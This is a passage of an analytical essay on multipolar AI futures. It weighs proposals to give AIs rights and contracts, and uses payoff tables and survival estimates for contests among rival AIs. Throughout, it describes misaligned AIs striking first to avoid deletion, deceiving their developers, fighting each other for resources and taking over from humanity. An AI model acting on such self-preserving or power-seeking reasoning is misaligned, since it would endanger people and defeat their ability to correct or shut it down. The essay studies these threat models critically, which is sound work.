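A world with several AIs also offers people some protection. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that small states often gain influence by joining coalitions, and people could do the same even if most of the AIs were misaligned. An AI that was slightly weaker than its rival might value human allies who controlled territory, power stations or chip factories.

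Developers would also have more than one chance to get alignment right. If the first AI can't stop others from appearing, its makers can study what went wrong and build a better one. Suppose only 10 percent of the first generation is aligned, but each new generation halves the misaligned share. The aligned share then rises to 55 percent in the second generation and 78 percent in the third. This works only if people can recognise a misaligned AI, and if the newer AIs become strong enough to restrain the older ones.

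*Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that many independent groups are more likely to catch a deceptive AI than one organisation testing its own, and that a single project would be a single point of failure. It also lists dangers of having many powerful AIs, including wider access to biological weapons and the constant possibility that one of the AIs will attempt a takeover.

### Giving AIs something to lose

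Contracts might give misaligned AIs a reason to stay at peace with people. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from current law, under which an AI is property that its owner may delete at any time. An owner who finds that an AI is misaligned will want to replace it, and an AI that foresees this will want to attack first. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the problem with invented payoffs.

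| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 that peace would have given them. Threatening to punish the AI changes little because it already expects to be deleted. A right not to be deleted is fragile because people lose whatever AIs gain from it. If a successful attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, no concession of this kind would produce a stable peace.

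Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. An AI might then design a vaccine for people in return for computing time. No court could enforce a promise between people and AIs not to exterminate each other, but courts can enforce small contracts like this one. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth more than the 5,000 that either side could gain from a surprise attack. Both sides would lose the benefits of future trade if they went to war.

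They set aside the possibility that later trades are worth less, saying that this would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But if each trade has more than a 1 in 1,667 chance of being the last, the expected value of all future trade stays below 5,000, however many trades are possible, and attacking is worth more. Rivalry among AIs makes an early end to trade more likely, because a third party might conquer either trading partner or discover something that makes people's goods worthless.

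Even with trade, mutual attack remains a possible outcome, because neither side wants to stay peaceful while the other attacks. If future trade is worth 5,500 to each side, each would rather attack once it thinks the chance of the other attacking is above one third. If future trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to five sixths.

The proposal also depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could find work even if AIs were better at everything. Suppose an AI earns $10,000 an hour from research and could do a set of accounts in one minute. Doing the accounts itself would cost it $167 in lost research income, so it gains by paying a person $40 to do them. But if it can run another copy of itself for $5 an hour, the copy can do the accounts for about 8 cents, and no person could live on that wage. Human labour therefore keeps its value only while computing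 power is scarce. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if people have nothing left to offer, and they limit it to AIs that couldn't reliably defeat humanity.

Their model also treats all AIs as one player. If there were several, a contract that satisfied one would not restrain the others. An interview with Salib in episode 44 of the podcast *AXRP* (2025) discusses whether AI rights could lead to war between AIs. An AI that can own property can buy the means to fight its rivals, and people might be caught in the fighting.

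*Beyond Control* argues that an AI with property has something to lose, so a fine could deter it. It also considers the objection that nobody gives thieves a right to what they steal just because they could steal it. It replies that governments are much stronger than thieves, and might have to bargain with thieves as strong as themselves. *Consider granting AIs freedom* goes further and suggests letting AIs own themselves, though it admits that this looks risky.

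Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, suggest restricting what AIs may own, among other measures. The two proposals address different dangers. Owning property could make an AI less likely to attack in the short term, but it could also speed up the transfer of land and energy away from people. Property rights also protect owners only while somebody enforces them. Salib and Goldstein note that the Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of wealthy Jewish merchants, even though this frightened away foreign traders and damaged the economy. People who owned a great deal but could no longer defend it might lose it in the same way.

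### Testing the 10 percent example

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer several AIs to one, and give an example in which each new AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If one AI takes over, people have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome, whereas if many survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned.

The advantage lasts only while the AIs are rivals. The table assumes that the AIs' chances of being aligned are independent and that one of them, chosen at random, eventually defeats the rest.

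| Number of AIs | Chance that at least one is aligned | Chance that the eventual winner is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 10% |

Having more AIs makes it more likely that people have an advocate during the contest, but it doesn't make an aligned AI more likely to win. It could even make that less likely if helping people takes a lot of resources. If one of ten rivals is aligned and is nine tenths as large as each of the others, and chances of victory follow the ratio formula with a decisiveness of 4, the aligned AI wins about 7 percent of the time.

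The AIs' chances of being aligned may not be independent. Developers train their models in similar ways, so a method that fails for one may fail for all. In the extreme case, either every AI is aligned or none is. If the chance that all are aligned were 10 percent, people would have a 10 percent chance of an advocate whether there were 50 AIs or one.

What could raise the odds is whatever an aligned minority does before anyone wins. It might expose other AIs' deception, help developers correct their training, or insist on a share for people in any bargain among the rivals. If it has a chance a of making people safe in this way, and the winner is otherwise random, people's overall chance is

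S × [a + (1 − a) × 10%]

where S is the chance that they survive the contest itself.

### Whether a shorter contest would be safer

The chance that people survive the contest, S, appears to depend mainly on how long it lasts. If the risk of extinction is a constant 5 percent each year, people have an 81 percent chance of surviving a contest of 4.2 years but only a 12 percent chance of surviving one of 42 years. If the winner were random and no aligned minority helped people, their overall chance would be about 8 percent in the short contest and 1 percent in the long one.

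But much of the danger may come from growth or conflict rather than the passage of time. If a leader starts with 60 percent of all resources, its resources must double about six times relative to its rival's to reach 99 percent. If each doubling carries a 10 percent risk of extinction, people have a 53 percent chance of surviving all six, whether the doublings are fast or slow.

| Risk of extinction | Survive 4.2 years | Survive 42 years |
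|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 81% | 12% |
| 5% a year at first, halving every decade | 83% | 50% |
| 10% per doubling | 53% | 53% |
| 10% per doubling in the slow contest, 20% in the fast one | 26% | 53% |

Of the routes to harm, accidental war comes closest to a yearly risk, because a warning system can fail on any day it is running. Waste heat and the loss of farmland depend on how much industry grows, as does the penalty for helping people, through the number of doublings in the formula above. Conflict could follow either pattern. Two closely matched AIs might go decades without a crisis, or face one every time a breakthrough upset the balance.

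The last row of the table covers the possibility that speed itself is dangerous. A doubling takes seven years in the slow contest, long enough to negotiate a treaty or replace a faulty system, but about eight months in the fast one. A slow contest could also become safer over time if people and AIs learned from near misses, as in the second row.

These differences determine how useful an aligned minority would have to be. Suppose the alternative is a single AI that takes over at once and has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If the risk is 5 percent a year, a 4.2-year contest gives people better odds as long as the minority has at least a 3 percent chance of making them safe. A 42-year contest requires an 85 percent chance. If the risk is 10 percent per doubling, the minority needs about a 10 percent chance for either length. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that a single gamble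 could be safer than prolonged exposure to conflict.

### Living under a misaligned winner

People who survived the contest would still be at the mercy of the AI that won. A misaligned winner would no longer need human allies against other AIs. It could cancel contracts because no court could overrule it. Nobody would be left who could build a better AI. If the winner still depended on human workers, they might be safe until machines replaced them.

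The end of competition could help people if the winner cared about them a little. While competing, such an AI might not risk spending even 1 percent of its output on them, but after winning it could do so safely. If its economy were 1,000 times as large as today's world economy, that 1 percent would be ten times what the world now produces. People might live very well on it, but only for as long as the AI chose to provide it.

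An AI that gave people no weight would have no reason to leave them anything. It might ignore them for a while, but it would eventually find another use for their land or the sunlight that reached it. People who had survived because a rival AI found them useful would lose that protection when the rival fell.
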